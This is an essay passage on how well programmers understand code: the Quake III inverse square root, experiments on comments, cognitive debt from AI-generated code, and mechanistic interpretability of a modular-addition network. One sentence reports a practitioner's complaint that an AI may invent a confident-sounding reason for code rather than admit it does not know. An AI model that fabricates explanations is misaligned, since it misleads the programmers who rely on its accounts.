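A famous function in the 1999 video game *Quake III Arena* lets us compare what code, comments and later analysis preserve. It computes the inverse square root, 1/√x. A three-dimensional game represents directions as arrows and constantly has to scale them to length 1, which requires dividing by a square root. The table traces the four main lines for an input of 16, where the right answer is 0.25. In the last line of code, "threehalfs" is 1.5 and "x2" is half the input.

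| Line of code | Comment in the game's code | What happens when the input is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| `i = * ( long * ) &y;` | "evil floating point bit level hacking" | The machine takes the 32 bits that store 16 and treats them as a whole number, 1,098,907,648 |
| `i = 0x5f3759df - ( i >> 1 );` | "what the fuck?" | It halves that number and subtracts the result from a constant, which gives 1,048,009,183 |
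| `y = * ( float * ) &i;` | None | It treats those bits as an ordinary number again, which gives 0.24155 |
| `y = y * ( threehalfs - ( x2 * y * y ) );` | "1st iteration" | One round of Newton's method improves the guess to 0.24958 |

The comments don't explain where the constant 0x5f3759df (1,597,463,007 in decimal) comes from, or why subtracting from it approximates an inverse square root. The only comment on a second round of Newton's method, which the programmers had disabled, is that it can be removed.

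Lomont found the code on a games forum and worked out its mechanism in a 2003 note, *Fast Inverse Square Root*. In his quick test, the code ran about four times as fast as the ordinary calculation, and its error never exceeded 0.175%.

The trick depends on how computers store numbers. The front part of the 32 bits records a power of two, and the rest records a fraction. If you read all the bits as one whole number, it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the original. For a number x, it is about 2²³ × (log₂x + 127 − s), where s is a small correction because the match isn't exact. The logarithm of 1/√x is minus half the logarithm of x. Putting that into the same formula gives:

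bits of the answer ≈ 1.5 × 2²³ × (127 − s) − (bits of x) / 2

The first term doesn't depend on x, so the programmer can work it out once. With s = 0.0450465 it is 0x5f3759df. With s = 0 it would be 0x5f400000, and the function would still work, but its error could reach 1.2%.

Lomont tried to improve on the constant. He calculated the value that gives the best first guess, but was surprised that it did worse than the original after the Newton round. He then searched nearby values for the best final result.

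| Constant | Largest error of the first guess | Largest error after one Newton round |
|---|---|---|
| 0x5f3759df (*Quake III*) | 3.43756% | 0.175228% |
| 0x5f37642f (best first guess) | 3.42128% | 0.177585% |
| 0x5f375a86 (best final result) | 3.43652% | 0.175124% |

He left the reason as an open question, but it follows from a little algebra. If the guess is (1 + d) times the right answer, one Newton round leaves a relative error of 1.5d² + 0.5d³. A guess 3.42% too high ends up 0.1776% off, and one 3.42% too low ends up 0.1736% off, so the best constant for the whole function biases the guesses slightly low. The constant in *Quake III* is 167 away from Lomont's final one and 2,640 away from the one that gives the best first guess. That suggests its author tuned it for the whole function, though it could be luck.

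It took longer to find the author. Beyond3D's *Origin of Quake3's Fast InvSqrt()* describes a search that Rys Sommefeldt began in April 2004. According to Scientific American's *The mathematical mystery inside the legendary ’90s shooter Quake 3*, even John Carmack, the game's lead developer, could only guess who had written the function. Beyond3D eventually identified Greg Walsh, who had written it at Ardent Computer to speed up software on a graphics machine, using an idea from his colleague Cleve Moler. *Fast inverse square root* (jpluimers, 2019) quotes Moler as saying he had learned the trick from code by William Kahan and K.C. Ng, and the comments in that code describe it. So an explanation of the basic idea had existed, but it got lost as programmers passed the code on.

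A comment like this one would have saved people most of the work:

```
// Approximates 1/sqrt(number) to within 0.18%, to scale vectors to length 1.
// Needs a positive number, 32-bit IEEE floats and a 32-bit long.
//
// How: a float's bits, read as an integer, are about
//    2^23 * (log2(x) + 127 - s)
// and log2(1/sqrt(x)) = -log2(x)/2, so the answer's bits are about
//    1.5 * 2^23 * (127 - s) - (bits of x)/2.
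// 0x5f3759df is the first term for s = 0.0450465.
// With s = 0 the function still works, but the error reaches 1.2%.
// A second Newton round cuts the error to 0.0005%. Left out for speed.
//
// Why not 1.0/sqrt(x)? This was about 4 times as fast when we tested it.
// Test again on any new processor.
//
// How we chose s: (only the author can complete this line)
```

The lines about conditions matter as much as the mathematics. On many 64-bit systems a "long" has 64 bits, so the original code can go wrong there. In 1999 Intel introduced a processor instruction that does the same job faster and more accurately. A maintainer who knows that the trick was used only for speed can tell when to delete it.

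Analysts have reconstructed almost everything in this comment from the code and public mathematics, but not the last line. Rose-Hulman's *Fast Inverse Square Root*, a university teaching page, says that the leading part of the constant can be derived but that nobody knows how the constant's author chose the rest. This is a small but exact example of what Naur meant by a lost theory. The loss does no practical harm, because Lomont could find a better constant without knowing how Walsh had found his. But the reconstruction took enormous effort for a function of about ten lines. Robertson's *A Brief History of InvSqrt* (2012) is an entire honours thesis on the function, and very little business software will ever attract such attention.

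### Do comments help, and do they stay true?

Experiments on comments give mixed results. For *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension* (1981), Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen prepared eight versions of one program, dividing it into modules in four different ways, each with and without comments. They gave each of 48 experienced programmers one version and a quiz about it. Those whose version had comments answered more questions correctly.

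In *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension* (Börstler and Paech, 2016), 104 students read code with different kinds of commenting, rated its readability, and then filled in missing pieces. The commenting affected the ratings but made no significant difference to how well the students filled the gaps. A programmer's feeling that comments have made code clear is therefore poor evidence that they have.

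Neither experiment asked people to change the program, which is when they most need to know the reasons behind the code. Letovsky and Soloway's study did, and the programmer who kept the wrong NCHNGE line had read documentation that correctly described the variable but didn't explain its purpose.

Comments can also become false without causing an error, because they don't affect how the program runs. Fluri, Würsch and Gall (2007), in *Do Code and Comments Co-Evolve?*, examined the history of three open-source systems. They found that 97% of comment changes were made in the same revision as a change to the code they described. This figure doesn't measure how often developers failed to update comments that needed changing.

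In *iComment* (2007), Tan, Yuan and colleagues used software to look for false comments. It extracted 1,832 rules from comments in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, such as that a certain lock must be acquired before calling a function, and checked whether the code obeyed them. It reported 60 mismatches, in which the comment was wrong 27 times and the code 33 times. Developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 by publication. The software could handle only a few kinds of rule, so these numbers don't give the share of all comments that are false. But the 33 code errors count against the common advice to believe the code whenever it disagrees with a comment, because the code shows only what the program does, and the comment may be the only record of what it was supposed to do.

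### Which reasons to write down

Programmers can't write down every reason behind their code, and they have to keep each comment accurate as the code changes. A reason is most worth recording when a later programmer can't work it out from the code, is likely to need it, and wouldn't notice a wrong guess.

Numbers and rules that come from outside the program, such as the library's three days, usually need a written reason. So do links between distant places in the code, like the one between NCHNGE and saving the database. Code that looks clumsy but was written that way on purpose needs a reason even more, because somebody will want to tidy it. For example, low + (high − low) / 2 is the safe way to find the middle of a list, but it looks like a longer way to write (low + high) / 2. A programmer who simplified it would bring back the fault that Bloch described.

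It also helps to record the alternatives the author rejected and the conditions under which the choice would stop making sense. In the text of his prime-number program, Knuth mentions another way to store the primes before choosing a simple list, but the code contains only the list.

Programmers can sometimes record the reason for code in a test. For example, a test that passes two very large numbers to the midpoint function will fail if somebody simplifies the formula. Naming the library's 3 something like DAYS_BOX_UNEMPTIED keeps the reason with the number wherever it is used, though the name can become false, as a comment can. A comment such as "charge a fine after three days" only repeats what a Python programmer can read in the code, and it will be wrong when the limit changes.

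### Goedecke and Hartikainen on partial understanding

In 2026 two programmers argued over whether Naur's view suits today's large systems. Goedecke writes in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* that partial understanding is the best anyone can do in a large system, and that Naur is "dead wrong" to recommend starting again. Large systems contain thousands of odd cases that even a team familiar with them couldn't reproduce from scratch. Successful rewrites replace one small piece at a time, which still requires changing the old system. Goedecke says engineers at big companies revive abandoned programs all the time, and that he has done it himself. He starts by following one path through the program from end to end, then branches out with careful changes.

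He allows that Naur may have had smaller programs in mind. The compiler GCC grew from about 100,000 lines in 1987 to more than 14 million in 2015. He also treats an accurate theory as one value among several. Letting colleagues write code, change teams or add legally required features makes the theory harder to maintain, and companies rightly accept that. He sees language models as a similar trade-off, since they make it harder to build a detailed theory but quicker to build a partial one.

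Hartikainen (2026), in *In defense of understanding the theory of the program*, replies that Naur never denied that people can learn an unfamiliar program, but that they do so by building a new theory and can't recover the thinking that produced the original. He also objects that a theory covers the whole program and its place in the world. It includes accessibility rules and hasty shortcuts because a programmer has to take them into account, so nobody can give up the theory in exchange for them. Goedecke answers that a programmer can value a simple theory and still give up some of that simplicity whenever a customer wants another feature.

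Much of this dispute is about what "theory" means. Goedecke uses it to mean an accurate picture of the whole codebase, which people can have to a greater or lesser degree, while Hartikainen uses it to mean whatever understanding programmers work from, so they can't do without one. Both accept that people can take over an unfamiliar program, that nobody holds all of a large one in mind, and that a complete rewrite is often impractical. Hartikainen goes too far when he says nobody could deny that a rewrite would improve a program's quality. A clean new program that no longer handles Goedecke's odd cases may be worse for its users.

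Naur and Goedecke do disagree about what happens to a program after a new team takes it over. Goedecke reports that he eventually could work effectively on abandoned code, and such revivals count against Weizenbaum's fear that these systems can only grow. Naur's second group also produced a working compiler, but he complained that its structure decayed over the next ten years, as programmers made changes that worked but didn't fit the design. An engineer who revives a program and ships features for a year or two may never see that decay. Since Naur draws on one compiler and Goedecke on his own career, settling the question would require following many programs for years and comparing those that kept some of their original authors with those that lost them all.

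## What happens to understanding when AI writes the code?

Naur thought that programmers build their theory of a program by writing it. A programmer who writes the library's rule on late fines has to decide how many days' grace to give, whether to count days when the library is closed, and what to do about a book that is never returned. They may decide badly and write nothing down, but for a while they know that they had to make these decisions. If they instead ask an AI system for "late fines with a short grace period", they may get the same two lines of code, with a three-day grace period that the system chose. They may never notice that choice if the program runs and passes its tests.

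Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes this using mental models, the pictures of a program that people use to predict what it will do. Writing even messy code takes enough effort that the programmer forms at least a partial model. A programmer can accept generated code without that effort. Storey acknowledges that programmers have long used libraries they didn't fully understand and copied code from websites without understanding it. With AI, the gap in understanding can grow much faster and is harder to notice.

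The effort left to the programmer depends partly on the tool. A chatbot shows code that the programmer copies or adapts. A coding agent edits the program's files and can often run the program and correct its own mistakes, so the programmer mainly writes requests and reviews changes.

### Cognitive debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to borrowing money, because a team gains time now but has more work later. Programmers call the result technical debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between how well a person or team understands software and how well they need to understand it for their present or future work.

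On this definition, the debt depends on the work. A programmer who plans to throw a prototype away next week can understand very little of it and have no debt. If the company decides to sell the prototype instead, the programmer suddenly has a large debt, although they know as much as before. Teammates can also cover for each other. If one person understands the payment code and the others know to ask her, their ignorance of it does little harm until she leaves. The definition sensibly measures people against practical understanding, but nobody can calculate the debt exactly because nobody knows what future work will require.

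Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt by where they are found. Technical debt is in the code, cognitive debt is in people, and intent debt is in missing or incomplete documents and other records. In the library program, technical debt might be five separate copies of the rule on fines. The team has cognitive debt if nobody on it knows that there are five, and intent debt if nobody recorded that the three days allow for the weekend. Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, while the other two grow.

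Her main example is a team of students in a course on starting companies. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking their product in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when she talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The story illustrates the idea, but it can't show how much AI contributed, since Naur described much the same trouble in 1985.

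### Finding planted errors

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people understood code they had written, code they had generated with an LLM, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The three programming problems were to remove the last line break from a piece of text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices.

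Each participant solved one problem alone, solved another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Each solution had to pass the researchers' tests. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person's results across conditions, and they varied which problem went with which condition. Participants read each description before finding out whether they could use the chatbot, and they didn't know that their understanding would be tested afterward.

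The experimenter then planted four errors in each program the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third problem. Participants had to find these errors, such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition, by reading the code.

| Code | Errors found | Average time spent | Seconds per error found (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 |
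| Generated with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 |

Participants spent 20% less time and found 11% more of the errors when working with code they had written themselves than with generated code. The researchers did not test those two figures separately for statistical significance.

They tested the measure in the last column, which combines speed and success and adjusts for factors such as the problem and the participant's experience. On this measure, people were about 22% faster with self-written code than with generated code. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.043). If there were no real effect, a difference at least this large would appear about four times in a hundred. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true effect could be negligible or large.

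The advantage of generated code over unseen code was larger and much more certain (52%, p < 0.001). This comparison is less exact because the number of errors differed, but people who had asked for code, checked it and got it to pass the tests evidently knew a good deal about it.

Participants took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a program alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chatbot. This saved them about ten minutes, though they later spent half a minute longer looking for errors. They also missed more errors in generated code, about one extra for every three programs. That trade-off may be acceptable for a hobby project but not for software that sends out thousands of invoices.

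Part of the advantage of self-written code came from memory. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. A person who remembers typing "greater than" can spot a "less than" without understanding why it is wrong. Memory also helps in real maintenance, but programmers forget even their own code, and this experiment tested them in the same session.

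In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues looked at how participants had used the chatbot. They measured reliance by the share of the final code that came from the chatbot, and low engagement by how much of the problem description participants had pasted into their prompts. Participants who scored higher on either measure tended to find errors more slowly, and the combination was worse than the two separate effects would suggest. This fits the idea that people learn by working on the problem. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so struggling may have led some of them both to paste more and to understand less.

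The participants were partly aware of the difference. Of the 33 with usable ratings, 12 said they understood their self-written program better, three said they understood the generated one better, and 18 gave both the same rating. Ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One said that once the tests passed, the rest was "a problem for my future self".

Each problem required only one method, which is a function belonging to a class, so the experiment can't show what happens in a program too large to read. The chatbot was also weak by current standards. To protect data, the researchers ran it on their own computer, using a compressed version of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3 with its reasoning mode turned off. When they gave it only the description of the grades problem, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. Participants therefore had mistakes to correct, which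 may have taught them something about the code. With a stronger model they might have learned less, though its code might also have been easier to follow.

### Why the experiments disagree

Four other experiments compared people who had more help from AI with people who had less. Two found worse understanding with more AI help, and two found no clear overall difference. The accounts of the experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Alakmeh and colleagues come from Oertel and colleagues.

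| Experiment | Participants | What they had to understand | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Short programs they had produced | Worse for generated code than for self-written code |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | A Python library that was new to them | Worse with AI |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | A small website they had produced | Worse with an agent than with a limited chatbot |
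| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | An existing web application | No significant difference |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | A programming task | No major difference |

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked computer science students to build a browser-based variant of noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their code. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own programs. The agent users produced more accurate programs in less time, but scored much lower on the questions.

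Agent users did worse on three of the four types of question: recognising which elements were in their program, recognising which versions of code were in it, and saying what a piece of code was for. They were not clearly worse at predicting how the website would behave if somebody changed a given piece, which is arguably the skill that matters most for maintenance.

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar sports application of 3,818 lines, first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 52% on questions about the application without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59).

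Sample size could explain some of the disagreement. The two experiments without a clear difference were the smallest, and with 15 or 21 people researchers can reliably detect only large effects. Qiao's study therefore leaves open whether Copilot does harm. The fixed order is also a problem. Participants already knew the application when they used Copilot, which should have raised their scores, but they had also been working for longer and may have been tired.

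The experiments also tested people on different kinds of code. Oertel's and Balepur's participants answered questions about code they had just produced, which they would have had to think through if they had written it themselves. Qiao's participants answered questions about an application that other people had written. Programmers with a limited task read only part of such a program even without AI, so using AI can't reduce their understanding of the rest. Without Copilot, Qiao's participants got barely half the marks.

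*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people who are still learning a field from people who already have the skill, and points out that the same person can be both. A professional who meets an unfamiliar library, for example, is a learner of that library. This is another possible explanation for why Shen and Tamkin found worse understanding among people who could already program. According to Oertel and colleagues, the effect was strongest in those who delegated writing code to the AI.

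Averages can also hide differences in how people use the tools. Although Alakmeh's group found no major difference overall, they described some participants as "AI-steered". These people did well while they had the AI, but struggled to explain what they had done or apply it elsewhere. When Qiao and colleagues divided their participants by comprehension score, the higher-scoring half went back an average of 10.8 times to look at code they had written or inserted, compared with 2.3 times for the other half. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes without looking. But these groups had only seven and six people, respectively, and the first group already knew more about web programming.

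These comparisons give programmers some reason to check generated code more closely, but they don't prove that checking causes understanding. Testing that would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to check the code or not. Researchers would also need to agree on what to measure. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) proposes scoring people's understanding of the solution separately from their understanding of the process that produced it, since someone could follow every step of a conversation with an agent and still not know how the final code works.

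It is also unclear how much the lower scores matter for later work. Balepur and colleagues then asked everyone to add three features to their website using only the limited chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better than the others because they started from more complete programs. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting program, the former agent users did worse.

That adjustment needs care, because a student who built a good website almost alone is probably a stronger programmer than one who got an equally good website from an agent, and a 12-question quiz on background knowledge can only partly correct for this. So the experiment shows that agent users knew less about their code, but gives weaker evidence that they would be worse at extending it. The students also had a few hundred lines of code at most, and they extended it straight away.

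### More code than people can read

Professional programmers now receive far more generated code than anyone in these experiments did. According to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic has reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Merging code means adding it to the shared version of a program. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in a high figure. The figure also doesn't show who made the decisions or how much of the code people understand.

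In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer overseeing the work. Reading that much code at ten lines a minute would take one person about 22 working weeks. Reading it all in 11 days would mean taking in 34 lines a minute without sleeping. One engineer can't have read it all carefully, so any confidence in the new program has to come mainly from other checks. One advantage of moving an existing program over writing a new one is that the result can be compared with the old version.

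Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and similar tools, mostly at large technology companies, and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Reading that many lines at ten a minute would take 17 to 33 hours. Another interviewee described a backlog of unreviewed changes, because colleagues produced them quickly and did not review each other's.

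At one organisation, the amount of AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. Reading that much would take around 145 people doing nothing else. The organisation could not say how much the extra code was worth.

Interviewees also found generated code hard to read. One said that agents tend to add conditions to functions that are already too long, even functions the agents wrote themselves. Another found a thousand lines that appeared twice because the agent had not removed the old version. People sometimes accepted such code knowing they did not understand it. One compared it to a landmine, but said he had no choice but to keep going.

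These accounts come from enthusiasts' workplaces, and nobody measured the code or the backlogs. Still, people who build coding agents have little reason to exaggerate this problem. Reading speed also limits how much code a team can review. If a team produces twenty times as much code and spends the same time reviewing it, it must either read a twentieth of it or read twenty times as fast.

### Explaining code before accepting it

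Many programmers conclude that somebody should still be able to explain any important code that a team accepts. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources on cognitive debt, most of them articles by practitioners, and found several versions of this rule. Some teams want the author of a change to explain, before merging it, how it normally works, how it can fail and why they chose the approach. One source describes an agent that quizzes programmers about generated code and blocks the change until they can explain it. Other teams limit each change to what a person can review in one sitting.

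The experiments support the assumption behind such rules that working code is poor evidence of understanding. In both Qiao and colleagues' study and Balepur's, success at the task did little to predict how well people would answer the questions. But nobody in the reviewed sources had tested whether the rules work. Tavantzis and colleagues say that their findings describe patterns in practitioners' accounts and don't measure how common those patterns are. Bloggers who write about cognitive debt may also be unusually worried about it.

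Following the rules also takes time. If explaining a change takes as long as writing it would have, the programmer has saved no time. Practitioners therefore suggest being strict only where mistakes do serious damage, such as in login, payments, data deletion and database migrations, and accepting less understanding of short-lived prototypes. Several of Oertel and colleagues' participants already worked this way. Eleven were more comfortable delegating tasks that were simple, unimportant or easy to check, and seven asked the AI for smaller pieces of code at a time.

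A programmer can also pass a written check without understanding the code, by asking the AI to write the explanation. Storey warns against this, because a team with complete documentation may look as if it understands a system when nobody has thought about it. An unexpected question is a better test. In the library program, a reviewer could ask what happens to a book that is exactly three days late, and then why. Anyone who has read the line can say what happens, but only someone who knows about the returns box can explain why.

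### Leaving the code to the AI

Some programmers think people will no longer need this kind of understanding. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees compared today's doubts about AI-written code to the early days of compilers, when people wanted to check the machine code themselves. Most programmers no longer look at it. Storey reports a related argument, that managers have always had to trust work whose details they don't know.

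The comparison with compilers is useful only up to a point, because a request in English has no rules that determine exactly what it means. "A short grace period" could mean two days or a week, and an agent may give different answers to the same request. Programming languages do have such rules, so people can test a compiler against them, and for some programs even prove that the machine code has the same meaning as the source. When programmers stopped reading machine code, they still had source code that specified exactly what they wanted. If they stop reading source code too, they will need some other way to specify it.

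The simplest way to do without understanding is to hand maintenance back to the AI. One interviewee said that when people couldn't understand the code behind a bug, they had the AI fix it and then ran the existing tests. Only 53.9% of the survey respondents who rated this practice considered it effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices in the study, even though the respondents build such tools for a living. Lyu and colleagues say that the practice bypasses the debt instead of repaying it. The team also depends on its tests to catch any mistake in the repair.

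A bolder proposal is to treat the code as disposable. The team would keep the specification, the tests and the other requirements, and have an AI regenerate the program whenever it needed to change. One interviewee suggested this, and 67.1% of respondents rated it effective. Lyu and colleagues describe it as an emerging alternative, so the figure may reflect how promising it sounds more than how well it has worked.

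Regeneration would let people forget how the code works, but they would have to know more exactly what it should do. If the library program's tests check only that a borrower who is two days late pays nothing and one who is ten days late pays a fine, a regenerated program could set the limit anywhere from two to nine days and still pass. To get the same program back, the team would need a record of the 3-day limit, and to know whether that limit is still right, they would need a record of the reason for it. Each of the odd cases that Goedecke described in large systems would need the same records.

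An AI can also explain code when somebody needs to know, so programmers have less need to understand everything in advance. This should work best for what code does and how, since the AI can read the code and run it. It works less well for why the code was written that way. If nobody recorded why a limit is 3, the AI can only guess, and one practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review complained that it may invent a confident-sounding reason instead of reporting that it has no answer.

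There is little evidence yet on how much people learn from these explanations. Balepur and colleagues compared students by the type of prompt they wrote, and the six who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average comprehension (64%). They may have asked because they were already lost, and six people are too few to draw a conclusion from. But a programmer who plans to catch up later by asking for an explanation can't assume it will be enough.

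The plan also fails when the AI gets stuck. Six participants in Oertel and colleagues' study described repeatedly pasting error messages into a chatbot, getting new code that didn't work either, and understanding the problem no better afterward. Stronger models will get stuck less often, but the problems they get stuck on will be harder, and the person who has to take over may never have looked at the code.

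People who build coding agents seem to expect that humans will still have to step in. In Lyu and colleagues' survey, 83.5% of respondents thought it effective for an agent to stop and ask a person when it lacks knowledge, while 53.9% said the same of handing maintenance back to the AI. But an agent that asks about the three days' grace can get a useful answer only if somebody at the library still knows about the returns box.

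## What do the makers of a neural network understand about it?

The AI systems that write code are programs too, but people wrote only part of them. Their central part is a neural network, which turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. People write the instructions for this arithmetic, but a separate program sets the weights, and nearly everything the network can do depends on them.

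### Training code and weights

A person can know every line of a program without knowing what it will produce. This one stores words and then repeats some of them at random:

```
import random

words = []

def train(count):
    for i in range(count):
        words.append(input("Type a word: "))

def generate(count):
    return [random.choice(words) for i in range(count)]
```

Suppose the author calls train(100) and leaves the room while a friend types 100 words. The author can predict that generate(100) will return 100 words from the friend's list, almost certainly with some repeats, but can't name any of them. The author fully understands the code but hasn't seen the data.

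The training code for a neural network also takes in data and stores something from it. The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and answers w × x for an input x. Suppose w starts at 1, and one example has the input 2 and the right answer 6. The network answers 2, which is too low. The training code turns the error into a single number called the loss, here L = (2w − 6)², and then changes the weight in the direction that reduces it:

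new w = w − η × dL/dw

The programmer chooses the step size, η. If it is 0.05, the weight goes from 1 to 1.8, then 2.28, then 2.57, and gradually approaches 3. If the right answer were 10, the same code would move the weight towards 5. Real training code does this to billions of weights at once, over an enormous number of examples.

One version of Qwen3, the open model that Oertel and colleagues gave their participants, has 32 billion weights, and much larger models exist. Several hundred lines of Python are enough to define and run such a network, and a programmer could read them in about an hour, although the software that trains one on many processors is much longer. The weights take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. The programmer who wrote the word program could print its list to see what it had stored, but printing Qwen3's weights would produce 32 billion unlabeled numbers.

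Programmers therefore cannot find some faults by reading the training code, because a model can make mistakes even when every line is correct. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, who had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given these patients less of it.

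### Which kinds of transparency do the makers have?

Lipton distinguishes three things people may mean by calling a model transparent. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Qwen3 needs roughly 32 billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word it produces. A person doing one per second without sleep would take about a thousand years. Lipton points out that any kind of model can be too large for a person to work through, so a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very long list of rules.

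Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, weight and calculation. The makers of large networks mostly lack this too. Lipton also warns that a part that looks meaningful can mislead. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For the one-weight network, anyone can prove that training works, because each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to 3. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood how the procedures for training modern deep networks worked, or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Much like users of the simplex method, the makers knew every step of the procedure but not why it did so well.

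In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel divided knowledge of computer programs differently. A person can know the algorithm, how the code carries it out, or what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. The makers of a neural network know how its code carries out the arithmetic, and they can record every number in a run. They also know the training algorithm, but they usually don't know what algorithm the trained weights carry out.

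Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people grow neural networks rather than build them, and that researchers must study the result much as natural scientists study the weather. Unlike meteorologists, though, these researchers can measure every quantity exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and change any number inside the network to see what happens.

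### Weights as a compiled program

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares a neural network's weights to the machine code of a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the code, and the numbers passing between its layers to the contents of memory. Engineers can often figure out how a program works from its machine code alone, so researchers may be able to do the same with weights. The field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability.

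The comparison with compiled code is useful, but it fails in at least two ways. Compilers follow known rules, and each machine instruction has one documented effect, whereas neurons, the small units that make up a layer, often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. A single weight can also take part in many computations.

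The other difference is that a compiled program once had source code and an author. Greg Walsh presumably knew how he had chosen the constant in the inverse square root function, even though nobody else does now. Training set each weight in a neural network to reduce the loss, but nobody chose its value. In Naur's terms, no programmer ever had the theory of the program, so researchers can't recover one and have to build their own.

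Researchers trying to understand neural networks may not succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the whole project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that handle new cases well. If the conjecture is false, some networks won't be understandable even in principle.

### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a relative of today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113).

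There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It had about 227,000 weights, calculated from the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give. Nobody programmed a method of addition into it. It soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

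Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the network had learned. It turns each number into a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113 for the number a. The whole number k is a frequency, and it determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, which a network can do with the school formula for the cosine of a sum (and a similar one for the sine):

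cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The network gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. The score is roughly a sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five frequencies, which in this network were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the right answer is c = 37, so a + b − c is exactly 113, every angle is a whole number of turns, and every cosine is 1. The table gives the rounded cosines for 37 and three wrong answers, on the simplifying assumption that all five frequencies count equally.

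| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

With the frequency k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. Only the right answer gets the highest possible score from all five frequencies, and no wrong answer totals more than 2.59.

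Following the network's own arithmetic for one sum would take a person around 280,000 multiplications, or about two working weeks at one a second. The formula in this explanation requires only five cosines for each of the 113 possible answers. People can therefore understand how this network works, even though simulating it by hand would be extremely tedious.

### Checking the explanation

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence. The weights that turn numbers into points had a strong pattern at only six frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of these. The formula had only five adjustable numbers, yet it accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores, one for each pair and each possible answer.

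They also changed the network to test whether the formula described how it actually added. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. If the network had been adding in some other way and the circular pattern had been a side effect, removing a frequency should have done little harm and removing everything else should have done a lot.

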